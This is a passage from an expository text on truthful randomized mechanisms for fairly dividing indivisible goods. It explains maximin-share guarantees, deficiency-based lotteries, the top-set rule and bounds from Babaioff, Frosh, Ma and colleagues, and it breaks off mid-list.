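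The final lottery therefore has at most m(n−1) + 1 outcomes, never more than nm. This limit is 13 in the example and 901 for ten agents and 100 goods. Each remaining outcome meets the guarantee, and the table of probabilities is still CUQ, so the mechanism is as fair and truthful as before.

A short list has practical advantages. Babaioff and colleagues point out that each agent can check that she gets her proportional share ex ante, which she could not do if she saw only the allocation that was drawn. Anyone with the reports can repeat the calculations made before the draw. If the agents don't trust the organiser to draw fairly, they can toss the coins together.

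The method doesn't always produce the fairest lottery for a set of rankings. For these agents, the three-outcome lottery given earlier always gives everyone two goods, but the linear program cannot find it because one of that lottery's outcomes is not on the list. In the second shift, agent 1 holds c, d and 12/11 of the other leftovers, so she always ends up with at least three goods. One of the other agents then gets only one good. If all six goods are equally valuable, that agent has half her MMS, which is above the 2/7 that the theorem guarantees.

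### How close the guarantee comes to the limit

The table compares the new guarantee with the limit of 1/H_n that Amanatidis and colleagues proved for rankings, and with 1/n, the best that a lottery based on the uniform table can guarantee.

| Agents | Guarantee, 1/(H_{n−1}+2) | Uniform table, 1/n | Limit, 1/H_n | Guarantee as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 50% |
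| 3 | 0.286 | 0.333 | 0.545 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.261 | 0.250 | 0.480 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.207 | 0.100 | 0.341 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.139 | 0.010 | 0.193 | 72% |

The new guarantee is better than 1/n only with four or more agents. With four, the difference is about one percentage point, but with 100 agents the new guarantee is almost 14 times as high. For two or three agents, the uniform table is better if the organiser has only rankings and wants the highest guarantee. For three agents, the exact limit is 1/2, slightly lower than the table shows.

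The denominators of the guarantee and the limit differ by 2 − 1/n, which is always less than 2. Since H_n grows without bound, the ratio between the two fractions tends to 1. But H_n grows so slowly that the guarantee reaches 90 per cent of the limit only with about 37 million agents.

Truthfulness accounts for only part of the difference. Babaioff and colleagues' guarantee for honest agents is 1/(H_n+1), so requiring truthfulness in expectation adds 1 − 1/n to the denominator. For ten agents, this requirement lowers the guarantee from about 25 to 21 per cent of the MMS.

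## Adding one number to each ranking

The lottery's portions of the leftovers are small because an organiser who sees only rankings has to assume the worst case for every agent. An agent who picks late may find all her valuable goods gone, so the organiser sets aside a portion for her even if her pick alone would satisfy her. Babaioff and colleagues reduce this waste by asking each agent for one whole number along with her ranking.

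### Deficiency

Before anyone reports, the organiser fixes the fraction α of the truncated proportional share (TPS) that the mechanism will guarantee. A good satisfies an agent if it alone is worth at least α times her TPS. Her deficiency, d, is the number of her top n goods that do not satisfy her, so it lies between 0 and n.

This number helps because it can distinguish agents who submit the same ranking, such as those in the proof of the 1/H_n limit. Suppose there are five agents and 1,000 goods, all agents submit the same ranking, and agent i values her top i−1 goods at 1,000 each and the rest at 1 each. Let α be 1/4. Agent 1 values all goods equally, so her TPS is the value of 200 goods, no single good satisfies her, and her deficiency is 5. Agent 5 has a TPS of 996 and four goods that satisfy her, so her deficiency is 1. Agents 2, 3 and 4 have deficiencies of 4, 3 and 2.

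With 100 agents, reporting a deficiency takes seven bits. Babaioff and colleagues note that agents could instead round it up to a power of two, which takes only about log log n bits but halves the guarantee. Either way, an agent needs to know her TPS to work out her deficiency. The TPS depends on numerical values for her goods, and one reason for using rankings was to avoid such numbers.

### From deficiency to demand

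An agent with deficiency d has at least n−d goods that satisfy her. If she picks in position n−d or earlier, one of them is still available, and she needs none of the leftovers. If she picks later, they may all be gone. But the goods outside her top n−d are worth at least d times her TPS, so a portion of 1/d of them would be worth at least her full TPS. Babaioff and colleagues therefore define her demand on the leftovers as

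- 0 if her position is n−d or earlier, and
- 1/d if it is later.

Without the deficiencies, the organiser had to allow for a demand of 1/(n−k+1) from the agent in position k. Her actual demand never exceeds this, because she has a demand only if d is at least n−k+1.

The table shows the demands of the five agents for two orders.

| Agent | Deficiency | Demand in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Demand in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
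|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.28 | 0.78 |

In the first order, agent 5 picks last, after the others have taken her four large goods, and needs nearly all the leftovers. The total is H_5, the highest possible for five agents. In the second order, agents 4 and 5 pick first and each get a large good, so the leftovers are more than enough for the other three.

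The mechanism still uses all n cyclic shifts of an order. Let W be the largest total demand in any shift, or 1 if every total is below 1. The organiser sets each agent's portion to her demand divided by W, so the portions in a shift add up to at most 1. An agent with a positive deficiency is among the last d in exactly d shifts, so her own portions add up to 1/W, which is also at most 1. The rest of the construction, including the rounding, works as before and produces the same table of probabilities, CUQ.

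Every agent gets at least α times her TPS in every outcome if

α ≤ 1/(2 + W − 1/n).

To see why, consider an agent whose pick does not satisfy her. Her portion is 1/(dW). By the same count as in the earlier proof, the leftovers she can receive are worth at least d − (2d−1)α times her TPS. Her pick again makes up for any loss from rounding, so her bundle is worth at least

(1 − (2 − 1/d)α) / W

times her TPS. This is at least α under the condition above. If W takes its highest possible value, H_n, the condition becomes α ≤ 1/(H_{n−1}+2), which is the guarantee from rankings alone.

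### When deficiencies are public

If the organiser already knows the deficiencies, agents can misreport only their rankings. In this case, Babaioff and colleagues order the agents from smallest to largest deficiency, and the total demand is at most 1.

If an agent in this order has a demand, so does everyone after her, because positions rise and deficiencies never fall. Suppose the first agent with a demand is in position k and has deficiency d. The n−k+1 agents from her to the end each demand at most 1/d. Since d is at least n−k+1, their demands add up to at most 1.

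A cyclic shift cuts the order into two blocks and puts the second block first. Deficiencies still never decrease within a block, so each block's demand is at most 1 and the total is at most 2. For the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 in the example, the five shifts have totals of 0.78, 1.45, 0.95, 1.03 and 0.78.

With W at most 2, the condition allows α = 1/4. The mechanism therefore guarantees a quarter of the maximin share (MMS) in every outcome, for any number of agents, and is exactly truthful in expectation (TIE). With five or more agents, a quarter of the MMS is more than the truthful lottery guarantees from rankings alone. With 31 or more, it also exceeds 1/H_n, the limit for rankings from honest agents.

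### Why agents would lie about a private deficiency

If the organiser has to ask agents for the deficiencies, sorting the agents by deficiency gives them a reason to lie, because their order affects the CUQ table and therefore their expected values.

Suppose three agents divide 20 goods, and α is 1/4. Agent 1 values good a at 20 and every other good at 1, and ranks b second. Agent 2 values a and c at 20 each and the rest at 1, and ranks a first. Agent 3 values all goods equally and ranks b first. Their deficiencies are 2, 1 and 3 respectively, so agent 2 comes first in the order, then agent 1, then agent 3. Over the three shifts, agent 1 gets b, then a, then 18 goods worth 1 each. Her expected value is (1 + 20 + 18)/3 = 13.

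If agent 1 reports a deficiency of 0, the order becomes 1, 2, 3. She gets *a* in two of the three shifts and 18 small goods in the other, which raises her expected value to 58/3, or about 19.3. The lie puts her directly behind agent 3, who leaves *a* for her, instead of behind agent 2, who takes it.

The deficiencies also determine the portions, but the portions affect only how the organiser carries out the table. A mechanism can therefore use private deficiencies to set the portions and remain truthful in expectation, as long as the order doesn't depend on those deficiencies.

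### A random order

Babaioff and colleagues draw the order at random. An agent with a positive deficiency d is among the last d with probability d/n and then demands 1/d, so her expected demand is 1/n. The expected total demand is therefore at most 1, whatever the deficiencies are. But the guarantee depends on the total in the worst of the n shifts, which may be much higher.

They prove that W exceeds 23 + 2 log log n with probability at most n^(−log n)/(2n), with logarithms to base 2. The proof treats agents with small and large deficiencies separately.

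- Agents with deficiencies below about (log n)² can have a demand only in roughly the last (log n)² positions. The one in the j-th position from the end demands at most 1/j, so together they demand at most 1 + 2 log log n.
- Agents with larger deficiencies each demand little. The proof groups them by size of deficiency and shows that a random order almost never puts many more members of a group near the end than one would expect. Their total is then at most 22.

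A random order cannot do much better than this in general. Suppose each deficiency is a random whole number from 1 to ℓ, where ℓ is about log n/(2 log log n). When n is large, a random order almost certainly contains ℓ consecutive agents whose deficiencies are ℓ, ℓ−1, …, 1. Some shift of the order puts these agents at the end, where they demand H_ℓ, which also grows like log log n.

The mechanism fixes

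α = 1/(25 + 2 log log n − 1/n)

and works as follows:

1. Each agent reports a ranking and her deficiency for this α.
2. The organiser draws an order of the agents uniformly at random and calculates W.
3. If W is at most 23 + 2 log log n, the organiser uses this order and sets the portions from the reported deficiencies.
4. Otherwise, the organiser sorts the agents by deficiency and uses the mechanism for public deficiencies.

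Both branches guarantee at least α times the TPS in every outcome and give every honest agent her proportional share in expectation. The fraction α shrinks only like 1/log log n, compared with 1/log n for rankings alone.

Only the fourth step gives agents a reason to lie, since reporting a false deficiency might trigger it or change the order it uses. For a given agent and a given lie, the probability that the drawn order fails the test under either her true or her false report is at most n^(−log n)/n. If it does fail, she can gain at most the total value of the goods by lying, and that total is at most n times her expected value from honesty. Lying can therefore raise her expected value by a factor of at most 1 + n^(−log n).

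Babaioff and colleagues call a mechanism (1−ε)-TIE if an honest agent always gets at least 1−ε times the expected value of any lie. Here ε is n^(−log n), where n is the number of agents, so it is about 1 in 2,100 for ten agents and 1 in 19 trillion for a hundred.

The other limits on truthful mechanisms still hold when the allowed gain is this small. Babaioff and Frosh show that a mechanism for n ≥ 3 agents can guarantee 95 per cent of the MMS only if ε is at least 1/(19n). For a hundred agents that is about 1 in 1,900, many orders of magnitude more than this mechanism allows.

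### The guarantee for realistic numbers of agents

The improvement from 1/log n to 1/log log n only matters for enormous groups, because the constant 25 outweighs everything else in the formula.

| Agents | Rankings alone | Rankings and private deficiencies | Rankings and public deficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.7% | 3.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 13.9% | 3.3% | 25% |
| 1 million | 6.1% | 3.0% | 25% |
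| 8 billion | 3.9% | 2.9% | 25% |

The mechanism with private deficiencies gives a better guarantee than the one that uses only rankings only when there are more than about 400 trillion agents. Below that number, H_n is less than 23 + 2 log log n. Since W never exceeds H_n, every order passes the test and the organiser never needs the fourth step. The mechanism is then exactly truthful in expectation, but it guarantees less than the simpler lottery.

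The constant 23 comes from rough estimates in the proof, and an organiser could choose a lower threshold. With a threshold of 4, the guarantee would be 1/(6 − 1/n), or about 17 per cent for a hundred agents, which is more than rankings alone provide. But orders would fail the test more often, and because the proof doesn't bound how often, it gives no useful limit on how much an agent could gain by lying.

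The result is therefore mainly evidence that a little numerical information can greatly improve the fairness a mechanism guarantees. Based on it, Babaioff and colleagues conjectured that some exactly truthful mechanism guarantees a constant fraction of the MMS. Ma and colleagues confirmed this a month later with a mechanism that uses full values.

### Indifference and safe strategies

When the order doesn't depend on the deficiencies, an agent who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer reporting hers truthfully or lying about it. The CUQ table depends on the order and the rankings, so every deficiency she could report gives her the same expected value. TIE allows this because it requires only that honesty be at least as good as any lie.

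Her report does affect what she gets in each outcome. In the example with five agents and 1,000 goods, suppose the organiser draws the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. All the agents submit the same ranking, so each expects 200 goods. If agent 1 honestly reports a deficiency of 5, she demands 1/5 of the leftovers in every shift. W is 1.45, so her portion is about 14 per cent of the 995 leftovers, and with her pick she always receives at least 138 goods.

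If she reports a deficiency of 0 instead, her demand is 0 in every shift, and W falls to 1.25. In the shift 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, agent 2 demands 1/4 and agent 5 demands 1. Their portions are these demands divided by 1.25, which add up to 1, so agent 1 receives only her pick, worth 1/200 of her TPS. The other shifts make up for this, and she still receives 200 goods in expectation.

The ex post guarantee therefore protects only agents who report their deficiencies honestly. It protects them even if others lie, because the mechanism meets the guarantee for every set of reports.

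Honesty is a safe strategy in this sense, which is Babaioff and Feige's term for a report that secures a certain value whatever the others do. A safe strategy need not be dominant. In the picking sequences with deadlines, for example, an honest ranking secures 1/(2H_n) of an agent's MMS, but a lie might bring her more.

A safe strategy may not even offer the best available guarantee. Babaioff and Feige prove that if a mechanism guarantees each agent a fixed fraction (below 1) of her MMS, an agent who knows nothing else about the mechanism can sometimes secure more by lying. Suppose one of two agents values three goods at 40, 30 and 10, and a cardinal mechanism guarantees three quarters of the MMS. Her MMS is 40, so the mechanism may give her only the good worth 30. If she reports 40, 29 and 11, her reported MMS is still 40, but the second good alone no longer reaches the required 30. She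 must then get at least the first good or both of the others, and either bundle is worth 40 at her true values.

In a deterministic mechanism, safe strategies protect agents even when everyone is strategic. At a pure Nash equilibrium, each agent gets at least the value that honest reporting guarantees her, since otherwise she would gain by reporting honestly.

With a lottery, the same argument guarantees only her expected value. If agent 1 reports a deficiency of 0 and everyone else is honest, no agent can raise her expected value by changing her report, so the reports are an equilibrium even though agent 1 may end up with a single good. The mechanism can guarantee fairness in every outcome only if indifferent agents tell the truth. An agent who cares at all about avoiding a very bad outcome has a reason to do so, but TIE is based on expected values, which don't reflect that preference.

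## Odds set by rankings, outcomes chosen with full values

A mechanism that uses only rankings cannot guarantee everyone a constant fraction of the maximin share (MMS), so a mechanism with this guarantee must use numerical values. In two mechanisms from 2026, each agent reports her values, and the organiser computes a table of probabilities from the rankings that these values imply. The organiser then uses the values themselves only to choose outcomes that fit the table.

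An agent's expected value depends only on the table of odds. If the ranking-based table is truthful, the mechanism is therefore truthful in expectation (TIE) however the organiser uses the reported values. However, agents are indifferent about which values they report for a given ranking.

### One coin toss for two agents

If there are only two agents and they have different favourites, the cyclic unit-quota rule (CUQ) gives each agent her own favourite for certain and a 1/2 chance of getting each remaining good. If they have the same favourite, each has a 1/2 chance of getting each good.

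For two agents, Babaioff and colleagues implement this table by tossing a coin once to choose between two allocations, both of which give each agent at least 2/3 of her truncated proportional share (TPS). Their lottery for any number of agents guarantees only 1/3 of the TPS in this case.

Say that a good satisfies an agent if it alone is worth at least 2/3 of her TPS. There are four cases:

- If the agents have different favourites, each keeps her own. The organiser splits the other goods into two bundles by pairs, as Bu and Tao do, and the coin decides who gets which.
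- If they have the same favourite and it satisfies both, the coin decides who gets it. The other agent gets everything else, which is worth at least her full TPS.
- If they have the same favourite and it satisfies neither, the organiser splits all the goods by pairs and tosses the coin.
- If they have the same favourite and it satisfies only one of them, the organiser splits the goods by triples.

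Splitting by pairs makes an agent's two possible bundles differ by at most the value of one good. In the first case, an agent satisfied by her favourite good alone keeps it. Any other agent in the first or third case values every good at less than 2/3 of her TPS. Her expected value is at least her proportional share, so her two possible bundles are together worth at least twice her TPS. The worse bundle is therefore worth at least (2 − 2/3)/2 = 2/3 of her TPS.

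The fourth case needs a different split. Suppose the shared favourite satisfies agent 1 but not agent 2. If the organiser split the goods by pairs, agent 1 might miss her favourite and get only about half of the rest, which may all together be worth just one TPS. Giving one agent the favourite and the other everything else would not satisfy agent 2 if she got the favourite. The organiser instead does the following:

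1. Put the goods in agent 1's order and cut the list into triples, adding worthless goods at the end if necessary.
2. Put the shared favourite in the first bundle and the other two goods of its triple in the second.
3. From each later triple, put the good that agent 2 likes best in the first bundle and the other two in the second.
4. Stop as soon as the first bundle is worth 2/3 of agent 2's TPS to her, and put all remaining goods in the second bundle.

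For example, take nine goods with these values:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Both agents have a TPS of 12, so each needs at least 8. Good a alone is enough for agent 1 but not for agent 2, who values it at 6. The first bundle starts with a. Agent 2's favourite from the triple d, e, f is e, and adding it raises the bundle's value to her to 10, so the organiser stops. Agent 1 values {a, e} at 14 and the other seven goods at 10, while agent 2 values {a, e} at 10 and the other seven at 14.

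This works in general because each bundle is acceptable to each agent:

- The first bundle satisfies agent 1 because it contains the favourite.
- The second bundle contains at least two goods from every triple. In agent 1's eyes, the good missing from a later triple is worth no more than the average of the two goods kept from the triple before. The second bundle is therefore worth at least 2/3 of everything except the favourite, and all of that is worth at least her TPS.
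- The first bundle reaches agent 2's threshold, either when the organiser stops or at the end of the list. If the organiser never stops early, the bundle contains her best good from every triple, so it is worth at least a third of her total value, or 2/3 of her TPS.
- The last good added takes the first bundle past agent 2's threshold by less than 2/3 of her TPS. The first bundle is then worth less than 4/3 of her TPS, which leaves more than 2/3 for the second.

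Each agent reports only a ranking and whether her favourite good satisfies her, except that in the fourth case agent 2 also reports the triple at which to stop. If she has already seen agent 1's ranking, she can do this in about log log m bits. Her k-th favourite good is worth at most 1/k of her total value, and Babaioff and colleagues use this to narrow the possible stopping points to a list whose length grows like log m. She has no reason to lie in this second round of questions, because the rankings have already fixed the table.

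### Why ranking-based odds cannot do better for two agents

No method can guarantee both agents more than 2/3 of their TPS, even if their values are known. Cut-and-choose gives two honest agents their full MMS, but Babaioff and colleagues prove that 2/3 is also the limit for the MMS when the probabilities depend only on rankings.

Suppose one agent values four goods at 3, 1, 1 and 1, and a second agent values each at 1. Their MMS values are 3 and 2. A mechanism that guarantees each agent more than 2/3 of her MMS must always give the top good to the first agent. Without it, she would need all three other goods, which would leave the second agent with one good, worth half her MMS.

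If the agents exchange valuations and ties are broken in the same order as before, neither ranking changes, so the probabilities stay the same. The agent who now values the top good at 3 never gets it, so the mechanism's guarantee fails.

The proof doesn't use truthfulness, so the same limit applies to honest agents if the organiser uses ranking-based probabilities. Honest agents can also reach 2/3 of the MMS from rankings alone, by repeating the picking sequence 1, 2, 2. For two agents, then, full values let the organiser make the mechanism truthful while keeping the same guarantee, but they don't raise it.

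### The top-set rule

For larger groups, Ma and colleagues replaced CUQ with another table, the top-set competitive rule. Each agent i nominates her n−1 favourite goods, which form her top set T_i. She receives good g with probability

x_{i,g} = 1/n + [g in T_i]/n − (number of other agents who nominate g) / (n(n−1)),

where the bracket is 1 if she nominates g and 0 otherwise.

Each agent starts with a 1/n chance of getting each good. Nominating a good raises the agent's own chance of getting it by 1/n and lowers each of the n−1 other agents' chances by 1/(n(n−1)), so the chances for each good still add up to 1. No chance can become negative, because at most n−1 others can nominate a good, and together they lower an agent's chance of getting it by at most 1/n.

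In an example with three agents, agent 1 ranks the goods a, b, c, d, e, f; agent 2 ranks them a, d, b, c, e, f; and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c, d, e, f. Each agent nominates two goods. All three nominate a, agents 1 and 3 nominate b, and agent 2 nominates d.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
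| Agent 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Agent 1's probability of getting b, for instance, is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/2.

To see that the rule is truthful, multiply each probability by agent i's value for the good and add up. Her expected value is

v_i(M)/n + v_i(T_i)/n − Σ_{j≠i} v_i(T_j) / (n(n−1)).

Her report affects only the middle term, which is largest when T_i contains the n−1 goods she values most. Any consistent ranking produces such a set, however she orders tied goods.

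The rule is also envy-free ex ante. If agent i nominates a good and agent j does not, i gains 1/n from her nomination and j loses 1/(n(n−1)), so their chances differ by 1/(n−1). If both or neither nominate it, their chances are equal. In agent i's eyes, her own lottery is therefore worth

(v_i(T_i) − v_i(T_j)) / (n−1)

more than agent j's. This is never negative, because no n−1 goods are worth more to her than her own top set. It follows that everyone gets at least her proportional share ex ante.

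CUQ lacks this property. With the same rankings, it gives b to agent 3 for certain, and agent 1 may envy her. Under the top-set rule, if agent 1 values a and b at 3 each and the rest at 0, she values her own lottery and agent 3's equally, at 2.5. Agent 3 does worse under the top-set rule than under CUQ if she values only b, since her chance of getting it falls from 1 to 1/2.

With two agents, each nominates one good and the top-set rule gives exactly the CUQ table. With more agents, the rule still favours people who want goods that few others want. In the example that limits the uniform table to 1/n of the MMS, only agent 1 wants the n−1 large goods. The rule gives her each of them with probability 2/n. On average she receives 2(n−1)/n large goods, which is at least one, so the organiser can give her one in every outcome.

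### A rule borrowed from betting

Ma and colleagues derive the top-set rule from a framework that Rupert Freeman, Jens Witkowski and two co-authors published in 2024. Freeman and his co-authors showed that truthful ways of dividing divisible goods correspond to wagering mechanisms. In a wagering mechanism, forecasters stake money on an uncertain event, and those with better forecasts win money from the others. Each possible outcome corresponds to a good, and a forecaster's probability for that outcome corresponds to an agent's value for the good.

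The link between them is a scoring rule, which turns an agent's report into a score s_{i,g} between 0 and 1 for each good. The rule is proper if honesty maximizes the sum of her scores weighted by her true values. The agents' shares of good g are then

x_{i,g} = 1/n + (1/n) · (s_{i,g} − the average of the other agents' scores for g).

An agent's report affects only her own scores, so a proper scoring rule makes the division truthful. If everyone has the same scoring rule, nobody envies anyone else, because an agent who copied another's report would get the same scores as that agent and would not gain from it. The top-set rule gives 1 to each of an agent's n−1 favourite goods and 0 to the rest.

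Other scoring rules let agents' numerical values affect the probabilities. Babaioff and colleagues had suggested that this might give fairer mechanisms for indivisible goods, but they expected the resulting tables of probabilities to be hard to implement. CUQ is built by averaging allocations of whole goods, which helps the organiser find fair outcomes. The scoring rules offer no such starting point, and CUQ is not a scoring rule when there are three or more agents.

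### Reserving valuable goods and compensating those who miss them

The main result of Ma and colleagues is that, for any number of agents and goods, one can always carry out the top-set table so that every outcome gives each agent at least 1/6 of her TPS. As with CUQ, rounding the whole table directly would not achieve this.

A good is high for an agent if it is worth at least 1/6 of her TPS to her, and low otherwise. An agent who gets a high good needs nothing else. If her probabilities for her high goods sum to at least 1, the organiser can reserve one for her in every outcome. If they sum to 1 − p for some p > 0, no lottery with this table can give her a high good with probability greater than 1 − p, so she must sometimes miss out.

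With four agents, for example, a good that f agents nominate goes to each of them with probability (7 − f)/12. Suppose an agent's high goods are the three she nominates. If one agent nominates the first good, two nominate the second and four nominate the third, her probabilities are 6/12, 5/12 and 3/12, which add up to more than 1. If all four agents nominate all three goods, her probabilities add up to only 9/12, and she gets none of the three a quarter of the time.

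The mechanism has four steps:

1. Reserve high goods by drawing a random matching. Each agent gets at most one, and an agent whose probabilities add up to 1 − p misses out with probability exactly p.
2. Give each agent who missed out a portion 1/k of every low good available to her, where k is 2 or 2np rounded up, whichever is larger.
3. Turn these portions into whole goods with the usual rounding method.
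4. Hand out everything that is left, with probabilities that bring the table up to exactly x.

The agents' portions of each good must add up to at most 1. An agent's expected portion of a good is at most p/k, which is at most 1/(2n), so the expected portions of all the agents add up to at most 1/2. The organiser draws the matching so that the actual total never exceeds this expected total by more than the largest single portion, which is also at most 1/2. The actual total is therefore at most 1.

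Limiting how many agents miss out at once would not be enough, as an example from Ma and colleagues shows, here with 100 agents. Ten of them each have 99 high goods and low goods worth only one TPS in total, and each misses out with probability 1/100. The other 90 each miss out with probability 1/10, but their low goods are worth ten times their TPS. On average 9.1 agents miss out, so a limit of ten would allow all ten agents of the first kind to miss out together. They would have to share low goods worth one TPS, so at least one would get at most a tenth of her TPS.

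The organiser instead lists the agents by the size of their portions, largest first. For every ℓ, the number of the first ℓ agents who miss out must equal its expected value, rounded up or down. The ten agents in the example have the largest portions, and the expected number of them who miss out is 0.1, so at most one can miss out in any outcome.

Some low goods are not available for compensation. The organiser may have reserved them for someone else, or so many other agents may have nominated them that the portion would give the agent more than the table allows. Each agent therefore gives up a number of the most nominated goods. The matching also limits how many of the other goods the organiser can reserve. Without this limit, an agent with 19 high goods and 18 small ones could miss out on the high goods while the organiser reserved all 18 small ones for other agents, leaving her with nothing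 of value. With 20 agents in this example, the limit allows at most two such reservations.

One matching can meet all these limits because they are nested. Every agent gives up goods from the top of the same list, so for any two agents, one's set contains the other's. The groups of agents in the first set of limits are also nested. The probabilities are therefore a weighted average of matchings that each meet every limit, as in the simpler Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem.

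### Where one sixth comes from

The calculation is easiest if no agent has a high good. Each agent is then certain not to receive one, so p is 1 and each agent receives a portion of 1/(2n).

1. All her goods are low, and together they are worth at least n times her TPS.
2. The table gives her at least 1/(2n) of every good that no more than half of the other agents nominate. There are n(n−1) nominations in total, so at most 2(n−1) goods can be more popular than that. She gives these up. Each is worth less than 1/6 of her TPS, so she loses less than n/3 times her TPS and keeps more than 2n/3.
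3. Her portion of what remains is worth more than 1/3 of her TPS.
4. Rounding costs her less than the value of one low good, which is under 1/6 of her TPS. She still has more than 1/6.

In general, let α be the fraction we want to guarantee and a be n minus the number of her high goods. Her low goods are worth at least a times her TPS. If at most d of them are unavailable, she gets α of her TPS whenever

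α · (d + 2k − 1) ≤ a.

Ma and colleagues consider how the nominations can be spread over the goods and prove that d + 2k − 1 is never more than 6a, so α can be 1/6.

Their argument cannot prove a higher fraction. They construct an instance in which half the agents nominate one set of n−1 goods and the other half nominate another. The agents in the first half give up both sets, which contain their most valuable goods, and the first three steps may leave one of them with as little as 1/6 + 7/(6n) of her TPS. But the proof leaves out what agents receive in the fourth step. In this instance, such an agent would get close to 1/3 of her TPS when n is large if she also received one good from her own top set. The mechanism may therefore be fairer than the proof shows, and the best fraction achievable with the top-set table is still unknown.

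For up to 31 agents, the lottery that uses only rankings has a better guarantee than the top-set mechanism's 1/6. With 227 or more agents, no algorithm can guarantee 1/6 from rankings alone, even if everyone is honest. The top-set mechanism is also envy-free ex ante for any number of agents. Its lottery has at most m(n−1) + 1 outcomes, and the organiser can compute all of it in polynomial time.

### What no truthful mechanism can guarantee

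A mechanism whose probabilities depend on the full values might guarantee more, but it too has limits. In November 2026, Babaioff and Frosh proved that no TIE mechanism can guarantee more than 2/3 of the MMS to two agents, 6/7 to three, or 9/10 to any larger number. These bounds hold even if the mechanism can use full values without restriction and throw goods away. The proofs adapt constructions that Zehan Lin and three co-authors devised for chores.

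The argument for two agents uses four goods and three types of agent. With the values of the third type scaled up, they are:

| Type | a | b | c | d | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| X | 2 + ε | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a TIE mechanism guarantees more than 2/3 of the MMS. Every agent then needs a bundle worth more than 2, and we can choose ε so small that 2 + ε is not enough either. An agent who reports type A needs a or all three other goods, and an agent who reports type B needs b or all three other goods. An agent who reports type X needs at least two goods, including a or b.

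First, let agent 1 be of type B and agent 2 of type A. If both are honest, agent 1 must get b and agent 2 must get a, because an agent without her large good would need the other three goods, leaving too little for the other agent.

Agent 1 could report type X instead. Agent 2 would still have to get a, because otherwise agent 1 would be left with a single good. Agent 1 would then get b and at least one of c and d, worth at least 4 to her. Honesty must be at least as good for her, so she must expect at least 4 when she is honest, and the same argument applies to agent 2. The two large goods are worth 3 each to their owners, and c and d add at most 2 in total, so the agents' values sum to at most 8. Each agent therefore expects exactly 4.

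Next, suppose agent 1's true type is X and agent 2 still reports type A. If agent 1 reports honestly, she gets b and at least one of c and d. If she ever got both, an agent of type B could report type X and expect more than 4, which we have just ruled out. So she always gets b and exactly one of c and d, a bundle she values at 3. The same holds for agent 2 if the roles are reversed.

Finally, suppose both agents report type A. One must get a and the other must get b, c and d. At least one of the two agents gets a with probability 1/2 or less. Let that agent really be of type X. She values a at 2 + ε and the other three goods at 4, so by reporting type A she expects at least

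(2 + ε)/2 + 4/2 = 3 + ε/2.

Honesty would give her only 3, so she would lie, and the mechanism is not truthful.

Together with the coin-toss mechanism, this shows that the best guarantee a truthful mechanism can give two agents is exactly 2/3 of the MMS, a third less than cut-and-choose gives when agents are honest. It also shows that basing the probabilities only on rankings does not lower the worst-case guarantee for two agents.

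### Three or more agents

The proof of the 6/7 limit for three agents is similar. It uses nine goods, six of them small, and three types of agent. Each agent must get exactly one of the other three goods. The proof again limits what one type can expect from honesty by considering who would want to imitate her. An agent of one type gets at most 7 − ε by being honest, but in at least one of the three positions she gets at least 7 − ε/3 by lying.

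The 9/10 limit needs only one lie. There are n + 5 goods, and every agent has the values in the first row:

| | n−3 goods | 1 good | 1 good | 1 good | 3 goods | 2 goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value of each | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 − ε | 3 | 1 |
| False report for each | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The goods are worth 10n − ε in total, so if everyone reports honestly, some agent expects at most 10 − ε/n. Suppose she submits the false report, under which her MMS is 9. To guarantee more than 9/10 of the MMS, the mechanism must give her a bundle worth at least 9 by her report. It must also give each other agent goods worth at least 10, ignoring ε.

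Her bundle is then always worth at least 10 to her. Only two bundles are worth at least 9 by her report but less than 10 by her true values: the goods worth 7, 1 and 1, and the three goods worth 3. If she received either one, at least two of the other agents would get none of the n−3 most valuable goods and would have to share what is left of the other eight, worth about 6, 6, 3, 3 and 3 in the first case and about 7, 6, 6, 1 and 1 in the second. Neither set contains two separate bundles worth 10 each, so she never receives either of the two bundles. The lie therefore raises her expected value from at most 10 − ε/n to at least 10.

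The false report puts the goods in the same order as the true one. Babaioff and Frosh show that small changes to the values remove the ties without affecting the conclusion. The 9/10 limit therefore holds even if all the agents have the same ranking and the organiser knows it, so that agents can lie only about their values. An allocation that gives everyone her full MMS always exists when there are at most n + 5 goods, so all the loss in this example comes from incentives.

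The table compares these limits with the best guarantees for truthful mechanisms and for algorithms that know everyone's values.

| Agents | Truthful in expectation | Limit for truthfulness in expectation | Guarantee with known values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 6/7 | 11/12 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 9/10 | 4/5 |
| Very many | 1/6 | 9/10 | Tends to 1 |

For four agents, the limit is higher than the best known guarantee with known values, so it does not prove that requiring truthfulness worsens the achievable guarantee in general. It does prove this for very large groups, because the loss disappears as n grows when truthfulness is not required. The true limit for large groups could be anywhere between 1/6 and 9/10.

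### How much temptation a fairer mechanism needs

A mechanism could exceed these limits if it left agents some reason to lie. Suppose an honest agent always gets at least 1 − δ times the expected value of any lie. Babaioff and Frosh calculate how large δ must be for a mechanism to guarantee a fraction α of the MMS:

- for two agents and α above 2/3, δ ≥ (3α − 2)/(18 + 6α);
- for three agents and α above 6/7, δ ≥ 2η/(102 + η), where η = 7 − 6/α;
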